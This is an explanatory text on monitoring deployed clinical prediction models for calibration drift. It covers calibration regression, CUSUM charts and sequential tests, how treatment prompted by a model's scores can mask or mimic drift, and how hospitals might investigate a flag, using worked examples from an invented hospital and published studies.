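### Testing the intercept and the slope

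The simplest version reuses the regression from the first section:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p),

where Y is 1 if the patient died. To test whether a is 0 (the overall level), the analyst fixes b at 1 and divides a by its standard error. To test whether b is 1 (the spread), the analyst estimates both numbers and divides b − 1 by the standard error of b. These are the average results for five situations at the invented hospital.

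| Situation | O/E ratio | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| More high-risk patients, every prediction right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A new treatment cuts the risk of high-risk patients from 45% to 30% | 0.85 | −0.21 | 0.85 |
| Every true risk rises by a quarter | 1.25 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Missing blood results make half the high-risk patients look like 10% patients | 1.21 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| True risks of 2%, 10% and 30% (errors cancel) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

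Errors that cancel out in the O/E ratio show up in the calibration slope. Over a quarter, the slope is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.08, which puts it 3.7 standard errors below 1. The slope stays at 0.70 when the neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department, while the O/E ratio drops to 0.89. Staff who tracked both measures would have good reason to think that the patients had changed and the model's errors had not.

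But the regression still can't separate a general rise in risk from the effect of the missing blood results, because it fits a straight line, which can change in height and slope but can't curve. The missing results add deaths only in the middle of the range, where the 90 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have 12.5 deaths on average instead of 9.

When the analyst estimates a and b together, a describes only patients with a predicted risk of 50%, because logit(0.5) is 0. For the cancelling errors, a is then −0.69, although the predicted total is right. Anyone who read a as the overall level would wrongly conclude that the model predicts far too many deaths.

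### Refitting the model as a test

An analyst with access to the model's equation could instead refit it to recent patients and compare the new coefficients with the old ones. In *A Comparison of Methods to Detect Changes in Prediction Models* (2022), Schnellinger, Yang and colleagues compared this "direct approach" with calibration regression, using simulated outcomes based on deaths after lung transplantation. They ran four scenarios:

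- nothing changed
- the proportion of patients with the event moved between 10% and 20%
- the coefficient of one of ten predictors moved between 0.2 and 0.4
- both of these changed together

Calibration regression tended to detect changes sooner than the direct approach, and more of its flags were correct. Both methods did well with large samples, but not when two things changed at once. The researchers suggest using calibration regression to detect a change in the overall event rate and the direct approach to detect a change in a predictor's effect.

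The second half of that advice makes sense because calibration regression uses only the total score, not the individual predictors. Suppose all ten predictors are independent, have the same spread and start with coefficients of 0.2. If one coefficient doubles, the calibration slope rises only to about 1.10. Measured in standard errors, the change in the coefficient is about three times as large as the change in the slope. Refitting loses some of that advantage because the analyst has ten coefficients to test, and refitting is impossible if the supplier keeps the equation secret.

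The failure when two things changed is more worrying for hospitals, because treatments, record systems and the mix of patients can easily all change in the same year.

### A curve that moves with every patient

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) announced a system by its researchers Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues that follows a model's calibration continuously. They wanted an alternative to updating models on a fixed schedule, which research had found inefficient and sometimes harmful. The system works in four steps:

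1. It keeps a calibration curve, which gives the current estimate of the true risk for each predicted risk. When a patient's outcome arrives, the system moves the curve slightly towards that outcome, a method called online stochastic gradient descent.
2. It measures the gap between the patient's predicted risk and the curve.
3. An algorithm called Adwin (for "adaptive windowing") holds a window of recent gaps and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points.
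4. If the newer gaps are larger by more than chance allows, the system flags the model and drops the older patients. It proposes those who remain as data for an update.

In a straight-line version, the curve is the calibration regression, with intercept a and slope b. Each patient changes a by the step size times (outcome − current estimate), and b by that amount times logit(p), where p is the predicted risk. For example, suppose a starts at 0, b starts at 1 and the step size is 0.01. If the first patient has a predicted risk of 1% and dies, a rises to 0.010 and b falls to 0.955, which raises the curve's estimate for such patients to 1.24%. If the first patient instead has a predicted risk of 45% and dies, b falls only to 0.999.

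The step size determines how much history the curve retains. With a step of 0.01, the curve at the hypothetical hospital would take about six and a half months to move two-thirds of the way to a new overall level. A step of 0.05 would shorten this to six weeks but more than double the curve's random fluctuations.

Davis's team reported that the system detected calibration drift accurately in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, most patients in the windows it proposed for updating the model had arrived after the drift began. A window full of patients from before the drift would bias the update towards the relationship that no longer holds.

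Adwin offers only limited control over false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that it bounds the chance of a false alarm within a single window. The system makes a new comparison with every patient, so false alarms accumulate for as long as it runs, and the bound is little help in estimating how many a hospital will get in a year.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a New York study that used a cruder scheme on real patients. Its three types of model predicted whether patients admitted with Covid-19 would survive for 28 days. The researchers checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the originals. This is useful evidence that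 the approach works during rapid change, although a model from the first weeks of a pandemic is easy to improve on. At the invented hospital, a window of 2,000 patients would span five months and include only 100 deaths.

### A CUSUM for the slope

The CUSUM in the previous section compares the model's predictions with an alternative in which every patient's odds of death have doubled. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, extend it to other kinds of miscalibration. In their alternative, the true odds are

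δ × (predicted odds)^γ.

This is the calibration regression with ln δ in place of a and γ in place of b. Setting δ to 2 and γ to 1 gives Steiner's chart. The four proposed charts detect predictions that are too low, too high, too extreme or not extreme enough. Their limits are calculated by simulation as each set of predictions arrives.

The charts' false alarm rate was set at 0.5% per time point, which should give one false alarm in about 200 time points. In simulations with a calibrated model, the average time to a false alarm ranged from 205 to 234 time points. When either δ or γ was doubled or halved, the charts signalled after 14 to 43 time points on average. Each time point had only a few predictions, but they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about half the cases were events. A hospital model with a 5% event rate would need many more patients to detect the same changes.

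In another test, which like the others involved no patients, they monitored a neural network that sorted photographs into vehicles and animals. Its raw scores were so overconfident that a score of 99% corresponded to a probability of about 66%, and the chart climbed quickly. After recalibration, the chart stayed within its limits for 7,500 images.

For rare events, the chart for overly extreme predictions needs different settings from those in the paper. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 1, the alternative turns a predicted risk of 1% into 9% and a risk of 10% into 25%. At the invented hospital, the chart would compare the 20 expected deaths with 57 under the alternative, and the cancelling errors would push the sum down. With γ at 0.7 and δ at 0.5, the total stays close to 20 and only the spread changes. The sum would then gain about 2.1 a month on average and reach a limit of 6 in roughly three months.

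Franck and colleagues describe the Vanderbilt system as working only for logistic regression. This looks like a misunderstanding, because the curve may be a logistic regression, but the predictions it is based on can come from any model.

### Testing groups of patients by risk

A test that allows for bends could detect the missing blood results. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, divides patients into groups, often ten, by predicted risk and calculates the z from the three-sigma rule for each group. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test adds up the squares of these values, which spreads its power over every possible pattern. Ebrahim's test checks for four smooth patterns across the groups: a shift, a tilt, a bend and a double bend. The monitoring software needs to store only four sums per group (observed events, expected events, variance and number of patients),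 and each new patient changes the sums for one group.

In 2,000 simulated runs, the test's false alarm rate was 4.7% after 10,000 patients and 5.4% after 100,000, close to the intended 5%. It stayed near 5% when the patients' risks were distributed differently from those used to define the groups. When the calibration slope was 0.8, the test detected the miscalibration after 2,000 patients in 99% of runs.

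That last figure depends on how many of the 2,000 patients have the event. At the hypothetical hospital, 100 of them would die, and an ordinary test of the slope at the 5% level would detect a slope of 0.8 about 77% of the time. With three-sigma limits, the chance of detecting it would be below 40%.

The 5% false alarm rate also applies only to a single test. When Ebrahim tested ten times and acted on the first positive result, the rate rose to 21%. Testing at the 0.5% level each time lowered it to 3%. The sums run from the day of deployment, so years of good results would dilute the effect of a new fault. He therefore recommends restarting the sums every month or quarter.

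Ebrahim tested the streaming version only in simulation, but he applied the underlying test to data from 69,987 American patients with diabetes. He fitted a model to half of them to predict readmission within 30 days and checked it on the other half. The calibration slope was 0.85, and the highest-risk tenth had a predicted risk of 16.9% but a readmission rate of 15.2%. Most of the evidence against the model came from bends in the calibration curve, which supports looking beyond the intercept and slope. Because he split the patients at random, this analysis does not test how well the method detects change over time.

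The test is also less prone to false alarms caused by data errors, but this strength matters less for monitoring. In a simulation of validation on new patients, where ten records in 1,000 had a reversed value, it raised a false alarm 8% of the time, compared with 16% for the intercept-and-slope test. The lower rate is better for deciding whether an equation is sound. But a hospital wants to know if faulty inputs are giving patients wrong predictions, and Ebrahim rightly says that checks at data entry should find those patients.

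### Looking as often as you like

Farran's own method, PITMonitor, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however often the analyst checks. It converts each prediction and its outcome into a number between 0 and 1, called a probability integral transform. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number is drawn partly at random. For example, a patient with a 10% predicted risk of death could get a random number from 0 to 0.9 after surviving, or from 0.9 to 1 after dying. If calibration is stable, each new number is equally likely to fall at any rank among the earlier ones.

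The software then bets that something has changed, starting with one unit of imaginary money and staking it on the ranks that have been most common so far. It raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Since nobody knows when a change will begin, the software divides the initial unit among bets that start at each possible patient.

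The guarantee makes detection slower. Later bets get smaller stakes, so a bet that starts after the invented hospital's first year, or 4,800 patients, would have to multiply its money about 460 million times to raise an alarm on its own. On the logarithmic scale of a CUSUM, that corresponds to a limit of 20 rather than, for example, 6. Observations made after a change also join the comparison group, which weakens the evidence, so the monitor may never detect a change that it misses at first.

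Farran ran 10,000 synthetic series for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. PITMonitor detected changes about as often as the best of seven standard detectors, but it took substantially longer when the change affected only part of the data. The outcomes were continuous, so the experiment provides little evidence about binary outcomes such as death or readmission.

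PITMonitor is also poorly suited to assessing whether a model is well calibrated. A model with a calibration slope of 0.70 from its first day would trigger no alarm as long as nothing changed. If someone then corrected its predictions, the improvement could trigger an alarm just as a deterioration could. PITMonitor is best used as a safeguard for a model that has already passed a calibration test, with a person checking after an alarm whether calibration has improved or worsened.

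### Setting the overall level aside

Many changes in the number of events are unrelated to how well a model separates high from low risks. When mortgage rates fall, for example, more homeowners refinance and repay their old loans early. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, tests a model of early repayment in a way that such waves don't affect. Hospital models face the same problem during an influenza winter.

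The method treats the number of events each month as fixed and uses only which patients had them. Suppose one patient has a predicted risk of 10%, another has 45%, and exactly one of them dies. The second patient's predicted odds are 7.4 times the first's, so if the slope is 1, the chance that the second is the one who died is 88%. If the slope is 0.7, it is 80%. These percentages stay the same if a bad winter doubles both patients' odds, because the ratio between the odds doesn't change. Xu extends the calculation to a whole month's loans and multiplies the evidence from month to month. The test flags a slope below a chosen boundary, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

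Xu tried the slope test on Freddie Mac data covering 1.3 million American mortgages. In the final test period, which began in January 2016, it flagged neither a model retrained every year nor one left unchanged. A separate monitor of the overall level flagged both models in January 2018. A third monitor, which tests for any change in the slope and reports its direction, signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. It has a weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20 months between false alarms.

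Two of Xu's other results apply to anyone who charts these measures. When he held the slope constant in the development period and redrew only which loans were repaid, the retrained model's monthly AUC varied 78% as much as it had in the actual data, so monthly changes in AUC are weak evidence that the model has changed. When he estimated the slope with the intercept fixed at its old value, the estimates had a correlation of −0.96 with the overall level, so an analyst has to leave the intercept free to learn about the slope.

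Together, the four newer methods have had very little testing on patients.

| Method | Flags a slope that was wrong from the first day | Flags a change in overall level alone | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration CUSUM | Yes | Yes | Simulated predictions and photographs |
| Streaming grouped test | Yes | Yes | Simulated patients; the same test without streaming on diabetes patients |
| PITMonitor | No | Yes | Synthetic data |
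| Credit-risk slope test | Yes, if it is below the boundary | No | Mortgages |

### Is calibration drift an early warning?

Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which tracking the AUC alone would have missed worsening calibration. Researchers used several methods to build models of acute kidney injury from patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tracked the models' performance to 2012. The AUCs stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk as the proportion of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

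In Kopanitsa's study, calibration often drifted before discrimination, which suggests that this may be a general pattern. Calibration drifted in all four AI systems in the study, and missing and late inputs gave early signs of trouble before outcomes were available.

The design has several strengths. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study, so updates cannot explain the drift. Kopanitsa used the inputs available at the time of each prediction and chose the calibration slope in advance as the main outcome for the analysis of causes. He treated the first six months after deployment as a settling-in period and repeated the comparison with settling-in periods of three and nine months.

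It is much harder to conclude that calibration fails first. A change in the overall event rate alters calibration but can leave the AUC unchanged, so the order may reflect differences in what the two measures detect. Monthly slopes are also noisy. With the invented hospital's 400 patients, a perfect model would have a slope below 0.8 about one month in nine. The basic unit was the individual prediction, so if a system scored the same patients repeatedly and the resampling treated those scores as independent, the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

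The link with missing data may not be causal, since two things that both worsen over time will correlate anyway. Clinicians also saw the predictions, so some of the apparent drift could have come from treatment those predictions prompted. The study supports charting calibration and missing inputs alongside the AUC, but calibration may not give a hospital early warning.

### What the extra detail costs

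Estimating the slope reliably requires a wide range of predicted risks as well as many events. At the invented hospital, where predicted risks run from 1% to 45%, three-sigma limits would have an 80% chance of flagging a slope of 0.8 after about ten months of data. If the model instead gave half the patients a 4% risk and half a 6% risk, reaching the same chance would take about 37 years, even with the same 20 deaths a month. On the short-stay ward, it is impossible to estimate a slope because every patient has a predicted risk of 1%.

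Testing for several faults at once also delays detecting each one. Suppose every patient's risk rises by a quarter and the analyst wants a false alarm rate of 0.27%. A test of the total number of events alone has a 50% chance of flagging the rise after about 5.5 months of pooled data. For the same chance, a joint test of the intercept and slope needs 6.5 months, and a test of four patterns needs about 8. Running a separate chart for each fault avoids this delay, but their false alarms add up.

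The results also depend on the analyst's choices. In the half of the diabetes data used to build the model, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected the model with ten groups (P = 0.041) but not with twenty or more. A smooth curve avoids groups, but the analyst still has to choose how much to smooth it, and choosing a step size or window length also sets the amount of smoothing. The hospital should fix these settings in advance, along with its rules for counting deaths.

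The invented hospital should probably keep the monthly chart of deaths, test the slope every quarter and draw a full calibration curve once a year. The first quarterly test would have about a three-in-four chance of flagging the slope of 0.70. Quarterly tests would usually miss a slope of 0.8, so the analyst should also test the whole year's data together.

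## When treatment prompted by the model changes the outcome

The calculations so far assume that a prediction has no effect on the outcome, but hospitals install models in order to change outcomes. For example, a doctor may see that a patient has a 45% predicted risk of death and give treatment that prevents it. The monthly totals then include a survivor with a predicted risk of 45%, just as they would if the model had overestimated the risk. Researchers call this performativity or treatment feedback. Van Calster and colleagues explain that developers fit the model to data from before such scores prompted treatment, so its predictions may become inaccurate once doctors act on them.

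### A useful model that looks faulty

Suppose staff at the invented hospital give extra care to every patient with a predicted risk above 40%, and this care lowers the risk of the 20 high-risk patients from 45% to 30%. Deaths fall from 20 to 17 a month. A typical month has a z of (17 − 20)/3.9 = −0.8, which is too small to notice. Over 16 months there are 272 deaths against 320 expected, and z is −3.1. The hospital flags the model for overpredicting, although the model has helped to prevent 48 deaths. A chart of the high-risk patients alone would reach −3 after five months, because it would leave out the chance variation from the other 380 patients.

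Recalibrating the model would make things worse. If the analyst fits it to the recent outcomes, the high-risk patients' scores drop from 45% to about 30%, below the treatment threshold. Staff stop giving the extra care and deaths return to 20 a month. The updated model predicts 17, so it now appears to underpredict, and the next update would raise the scores again.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same problem with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the treatment works, the predicted drop never happens. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, since apparently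 poor performance could be a sign of success when adherence is high. But adherence alone can't distinguish a successful model from one that leads staff to treat patients who were never at high risk.

A silent trial, in which the model runs but staff don't see its scores, gives a better clue. If the O/E ratio was 1.00 during the trial and 0.85 after staff began to see the scores, treatment is the likely explanation. But even with a full year of data from each period, that difference is only about two standard errors at the invented hospital.

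### When treatment hides a fault

Treatment can also make a failing model look accurate. Suppose every patient's risk without the extra care rises by a quarter, and the care still removes a third of the risk for the high-risk group. The care would reduce deaths from 25 a month to about 21, and the O/E ratio from 1.25 to 1.06. The hospital would then need more than seven years of pooled data for an even chance of flagging the model, compared with five and a half months if nobody acted on the scores.

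If untreated risk rose from 45% to 67.5% in the high-risk group alone, treatment would bring that group's risk back to exactly 45%. The O/E ratio and the calibration slope would both be 1.00, even though the model would give doctors an estimate far below these patients' actual risk without treatment.

One partial remedy is to set the baseline during live use, after treatment habits have settled. With a baseline of 17 deaths, detecting the general rise to 21 would take about seven months of pooled data. This remedy works only as long as staff keep treating the same kinds of patients with the same success.

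A model's predictions can also contribute to the deaths it predicts if they lead clinicians to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. If the developers retrain the model on such patients, it may predict a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. The model's calibration looks excellent throughout, even if ECMO would have saved some of these patients.

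Discrimination is also an unreliable guide to whether a deployed model helps patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a harmful model can keep or improve its AUC after deployment. They analyse a simple case with two types of patient, in which either everyone or no one was treated before deployment. If no one was treated before and doctors now treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome, a rise in AUC means the model has done harm, and a fall means it has helped.

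The invented hospital follows the same pattern. When treatment lowers the high-risk group's mortality to 30%, the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.82. If treatment instead raised the group's mortality to 60%, the AUC would rise to 0.87, and anyone who tracked only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If the same share of patients with a given score still has the event, acting on the score has not changed their outcomes. This holds only if nothing else has changed. In the example where treatment offset a rise in risk to 67.5%, the model stayed perfectly calibrated and staff were saving lives with it. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat stable calibration as proof that a model is doing any good.

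### Charting only the untreated patients

Monitoring can exclude patients who received the extra treatment, since the model predicts what happens without it, but staff decisions then determine which patients remain. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses TREWS, a sepsis warning system that predicts septic shock under standard care. Clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so the group of untreated patients may change as their trust in it changes.

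Suppose the invented hospital monitors the share of untreated patients the model misclassifies, counting a score above 40% as a prediction of death. While staff treat all 20 high-risk patients, the chart covers only the other 380. About 11 of them die despite being predicted to survive, an error rate of 2.9%. Then staff lose faith in the model and stop using it to decide whom to treat. The chart now includes the 20 high-risk patients, 11 of whom survive despite being predicted to die. The error rate rises to 22 in 400, or 5.5%, in a typical month, which is above a three-sigma limit set around the old rate, even though every predicted risk is as accurate as before.

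The O/E ratio is more robust, because it would stay at 1.00 in this example. But it can still change if the model has errors that cancel out. With true risks of 2%, 10% and 30%, the ratio is 1.00 when nobody receives extra treatment. If staff begin treating all the high-risk patients, the untreated group has 14 deaths against 11 expected, a ratio of 1.27. After about ten months of pooled data, the hospital would flag the model for deterioration even though it had not deteriorated.

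Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden rise in staff's trust in the model. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, staff treated about 60% up to the 200th patient and about 88% afterwards. The relationship between predictions and outcomes did not change, but a CUSUM of the overall misclassification rate among untreated patients raised far too many false alarms.

Statisticians often correct for this kind of selection by weighting the untreated patients. If a certain type of patient has a 5% chance of going untreated, each untreated patient of that type counts as 20. The weights require a good estimate of every patient's chance of treatment, which is hard to get while staff's trust in the model is changing. Weighting also fails when staff treat every high-risk patient, because no untreated high-risk patients are left to weight. Staff are more likely to do this when the model is more accurate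 and they trust it more.

### Comparing patients with the same score

Feng and colleagues instead propose comparing untreated patients only with earlier untreated patients who had the same predicted risk. If staff treat 5 of the 20 high-risk patients one month and 15 the next, fewer are left untreated, but the share of them who die can stay the same. The null hypothesis is that the calibration curve for outcomes without treatment stays the same. If staff also consider other recorded characteristics, such as age, when deciding whom to treat, the analyst compares patients who match on those too.

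The comparison is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is conditional exchangeability. Write Y(0) for the outcome a patient would have without the extra treatment, and A for whether the patient gets it. The assumption is that

Y(0) is independent of A, given the predicted risk and the recorded characteristics used in the comparison.

This assumes that, among patients who match on the recorded variables, staff do not selectively treat those who are actually sicker. The assumption fails if a doctor treats a patient because of something that is not in the data, such as a grey complexion.

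The second assumption, constant selection bias, allows doctors to do this, provided the effect stays the same:

For patients with score q, the risk that all of them would have without treatment, minus the observed risk among those who were untreated, equals h(q), which stays the same over time.

Suppose doctors treat the sickest of the patients who score 45%, and the rest have a mortality of 35%, a gap (h) of 10 percentage points. If the whole group's risk rises to 55% and the untreated patients' mortality to 45%, the gap is unchanged and the chart correctly shows a rise of 10 points. The hospital can therefore detect a change even though it cannot tell from these patients whether the score of 45% was originally right. The analyst has to measure the change in percentage points, because a gap that stays constant in risk does not stay constant in log-odds.

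Trust in the model can change under either assumption. Neither assumption can be fully tested, because nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. The second seems more believable for a busy ward, but it also fails if doctors start to rely more on their own judgement when they suspect the model is getting worse.

### A CUSUM with limits that move

Feng and colleagues then test for a change with a score-based CUSUM. The word "score" here is a statistical term for the slope of the log-likelihood, which shows the direction in which each outcome pulls the estimates. In the logistic version, the method works roughly as follows:

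1. Fit a calibration regression to an initial set of untreated patients, during which the model is assumed to be stable.
2. For each new untreated patient, take the outcome (1 or 0) minus the risk estimated from earlier patients. This is the VLAD's score with the sign reversed. A second running total multiplies these numbers by the predicted risk, so that the chart can also detect a change in the slope.
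3. Add up the contributions from every possible starting point to the present, and plot the largest total, ignoring its sign.
4. Set a new limit at each step by simulation, like the dynamic limits described earlier.

Unlike the CUSUM of Steiner and colleagues, this chart doesn't require the analyst to choose the size or direction of the shift in advance. Its limits allow for changes in which patients go untreated and for error in the initial estimates. The analyst sets the total chance of a false alarm, such as 10%, over a fixed monitoring period instead of setting an average run length.

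In simulations without any change, the false alarm rate was above the intended 10% when the initial dataset was small and approached 10% as the dataset grew. A small hospital may therefore struggle to start monitoring, because only its untreated patients count toward the initial dataset.

Feng and colleagues also simulated three levels of trust. With low trust, every patient had about a 50% chance of treatment. With medium trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. With high trust, a patient with a predicted risk of 60% had a 92% chance of treatment and one with a predicted risk of 40% had an 8% chance. The model's errors grew most among patients with the highest predicted risks.

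Greater trust in the model delayed detection because staff treated most of the patients whose predictions had become inaccurate. The new CUSUM detected the change more often than a Bayesian method at low and medium trust, and about as often at high trust. A CUSUM that used weighting never detected the change at high trust, even though the researchers gave it the true probabilities of treatment. But trust made little difference to detection when the errors also grew among low-risk patients, whom staff rarely treated.

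They also deliberately violated the assumption of constant selection bias by having doctors begin to act on an unrecorded risk factor. In the worst case, this began at the same moment as the real change, and the chance of detecting that change fell by 30%. The researchers consider such exact timing unlikely. They designed this violation to hide the change, and one that exaggerated the change could cause false alarms instead.

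### Nausea after surgery during the pandemic

The researchers tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Using data from January 2018 to May 2019, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They used the first 200 patients to set up the chart and started monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm.

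The chart flagged the model in late 2020. An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), adds that the plotted statistic had begun rising in May. The researchers offer three possible explanations: the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health.

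The first explanation is a problem for the method, which assumes that, among patients with the same predicted risk, treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have without it. If a new drug policy changed which of those patients went untreated, it could have moved the chart without any change in the accuracy of the predictions. The analysis was also retrospective, and the anaesthetists had chosen drugs on grounds other than the model's predictions, which makes the assumption harder to accept. The example shows that the chart can be produced from real records, but it is weak evidence that the method can distinguish drift from treatment feedback.

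When the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, the chart produced no alert and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, still not much better than chance. That chart started in October 2020, months after the apparent change in May, so comparing the two results is not a fair test of whether retraining prevented the decay.

### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares several charts for monitoring a hypothetical model of unplanned readmission within 30 days. The model predicts two risks for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment after five days and one without. This avoids part of the feedback problem, because the hospital can compare each outcome with the prediction for the care the patient received. If the invented model predicted a 45% risk of death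 for its high-risk patients without extra care and 30% with it, and staff treated all of them, expected deaths would be 17 and the O/E ratio would be 1.00. But developers need good evidence on how well the treatment works, ideally from randomised trials.

The researchers considered three criteria. The first requires the average positive and negative predictive values to stay above set thresholds. These values are the proportions of correct predictions among patients predicted to be readmitted and among those predicted not to be. The second applies the same test within chosen subgroups. The third requires that predictions not be overconfident in any subgroup, meaning closer to 0% or 100% than the true risk by more than a set tolerance. The hospital can check each criterion with data from ordinary care or from patients whose follow-up it assigns at random.

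| Criterion | Data | What the chart needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Randomised | A known chance of each option for every patient, never 0% or 100% |
| Average predictive values | Ordinary care | A preliminary study of how staff choose; some patients of every kind under each option; no unrecorded reasons for the choice that affect the outcome |
| Predictive values by subgroup | Randomised | As for the average, plus a list of subgroups and a threshold for each |
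| Predictive values by subgroup | Ordinary care | As for the average, plus a list of subgroups and a threshold for each |
| No overconfident predictions | Randomised | A list of subgroups and a tolerance |
| No overconfident predictions | Ordinary care | A list of subgroups and a tolerance; no unrecorded reasons for the choice that affect the outcome |

The simulated model began to fail at the 500th patient. The 12 scenarios differed in whether the risk changed with or without follow-up, which patients were affected, and whether the change was 10 or 20 percentage points. Each chart had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

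Of the six charts, the two designed to detect overconfidence were consistently the best at detecting the failure, especially when it was small or affected few patients. Of the other two criteria, neither was always faster. A seventh chart, which ignored treatment feedback, was the fastest when the failure affected everyone and among the slowest in some other scenarios. It was fast partly because follow-up appointments had already lowered the apparent predictive value when the model was introduced, which moved the chart toward a flag before the failure began.

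The comparison favored the overconfidence criterion. According to the appendix of an earlier version, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), the simulated failure lowered actual risks above 50% and raised those below 50%. This made the model's predictions overconfident, which is what the criterion tests for. At the invented hospital, where no predicted risk exceeds 45%, the same chart would flag only predictions that were too low and would miss a model that overpredicted.

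Randomising follow-up had only a limited benefit. It gave more patients follow-up than ordinary care did, which sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with follow-up but slowed it when the risk changed for patients without. For the overconfidence criterion, it made little difference whether the data came from randomised follow-up or ordinary care. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence with data from ordinary care is a reasonable choice for this model. This option is also the easiest to run, but the hospital has to assume that it has recorded every important reason for offering an appointment.

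### Withholding predictions at random

If staff treat nearly every high-risk patient, no analysis of ordinary records can show reliably what would have happened without treatment. To find out, the hospital could hide the model's score or alert for a random share of patients, whom doctors would still treat as they saw fit. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* mentions this option for cases where it is "deemed ethical". *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses similar tests to decide whether predictions are changing outcomes, and suggests repeating them because the answer may change over time.

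Suppose the invented hospital hides some alerts to find out whether high-risk patients' risk of death without an alert is still 45% or has dropped to 30%. With a three-sigma threshold, it needs about 100 high-risk patients with hidden alerts for an even chance of detecting the drop. Reaching that number would take just over four years if the hospital hid one alert in ten, and ten months if it hid half. If the risk is still 45% and alerts reduce it to 30%, about 15 of those 100 patients will die because their alerts were hidden.

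Once a hospital has good evidence that a model's alerts save lives, it should not withhold them from some patients just to keep a monitoring chart accurate. Withholding alerts is much easier to justify before anyone knows whether they help, since they can also lead to needless treatment or distract staff from other patients. A hospital that cannot train every ward at once could choose at random which wards start first. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomise whole units or hospitals in this way, which also address the more important question of whether patients do better when staff use the model. They warn that such trials are often expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

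After that stage, withholding alerts is easiest to defend where a missed alert does little harm. Staff can treat vomiting after surgery when it happens, but a patient with untreated sepsis may die. The hospital could also withhold alerts only for patients just above the treatment threshold, where the decision to treat is closest, although this would provide little information about the patients at highest risk, whose outcomes treatment is most likely to have changed. It could also set a rule in advance for stopping early.

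## Investigating a flag and deciding what to do

A flag means only that observed and predicted events differ by more than the limits allow. To find out why, staff should start with checks that take minutes and end with those that take months. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) describes a monitoring programme in Queensland that arranges the steps as a pyramid, with questions about data at the base and questions about quality of care higher up. A similar order is suitable for investigating a prediction model.

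| Possible cause | Evidence that helps to settle it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Results from later months, which nobody picked out for being unusual |
| Broken or late data | Counts of patients, scores and missing values; scores recalculated from complete records |
| Changed outcome recording | Dates of changes to codes, definitions or the link to the death register; a second source of deaths |
| Changed case mix | The O/E ratio in each risk group; characteristics the model ignores, such as frailty |
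| Changed care | Case notes, treatment times and staffing; the O/E ratio on each ward |
| Changed relation between predictors and outcome | The calibration slope and each predictor's effect in recent patients, once the other causes are accounted for |

Several causes often occur together (*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*), so finding one is no reason to stop looking for others.

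If more patients are dying than predicted, senior clinicians should hear about it on the first day, before anyone has finished checking the data, because a full investigation can be very slow. Imperial College London sends English hospitals an alert letter when deaths in any of 122 diagnosis and procedure groups exceed the predicted number. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, found that the letter went out a median of 15 weeks after the chart tracking deaths crossed its limit. Investigations that included a review of case notes took a median of one year.

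The regulator asked hospitals to investigate 154 of these alerts. The hospitals found care that could be improved in 69% of cases, about half of which also had problems with the coding of diagnoses. They blamed coding alone in 14% and case mix in 2%, and saw nothing to improve in 11%. They thought poor care might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25% of cases. Reviewers typically read the notes of 24 patients, which would probably turn up something to improve in any hospital, and the study had no comparison group without alerts, so these findings don't establish that most flags result from bad care.

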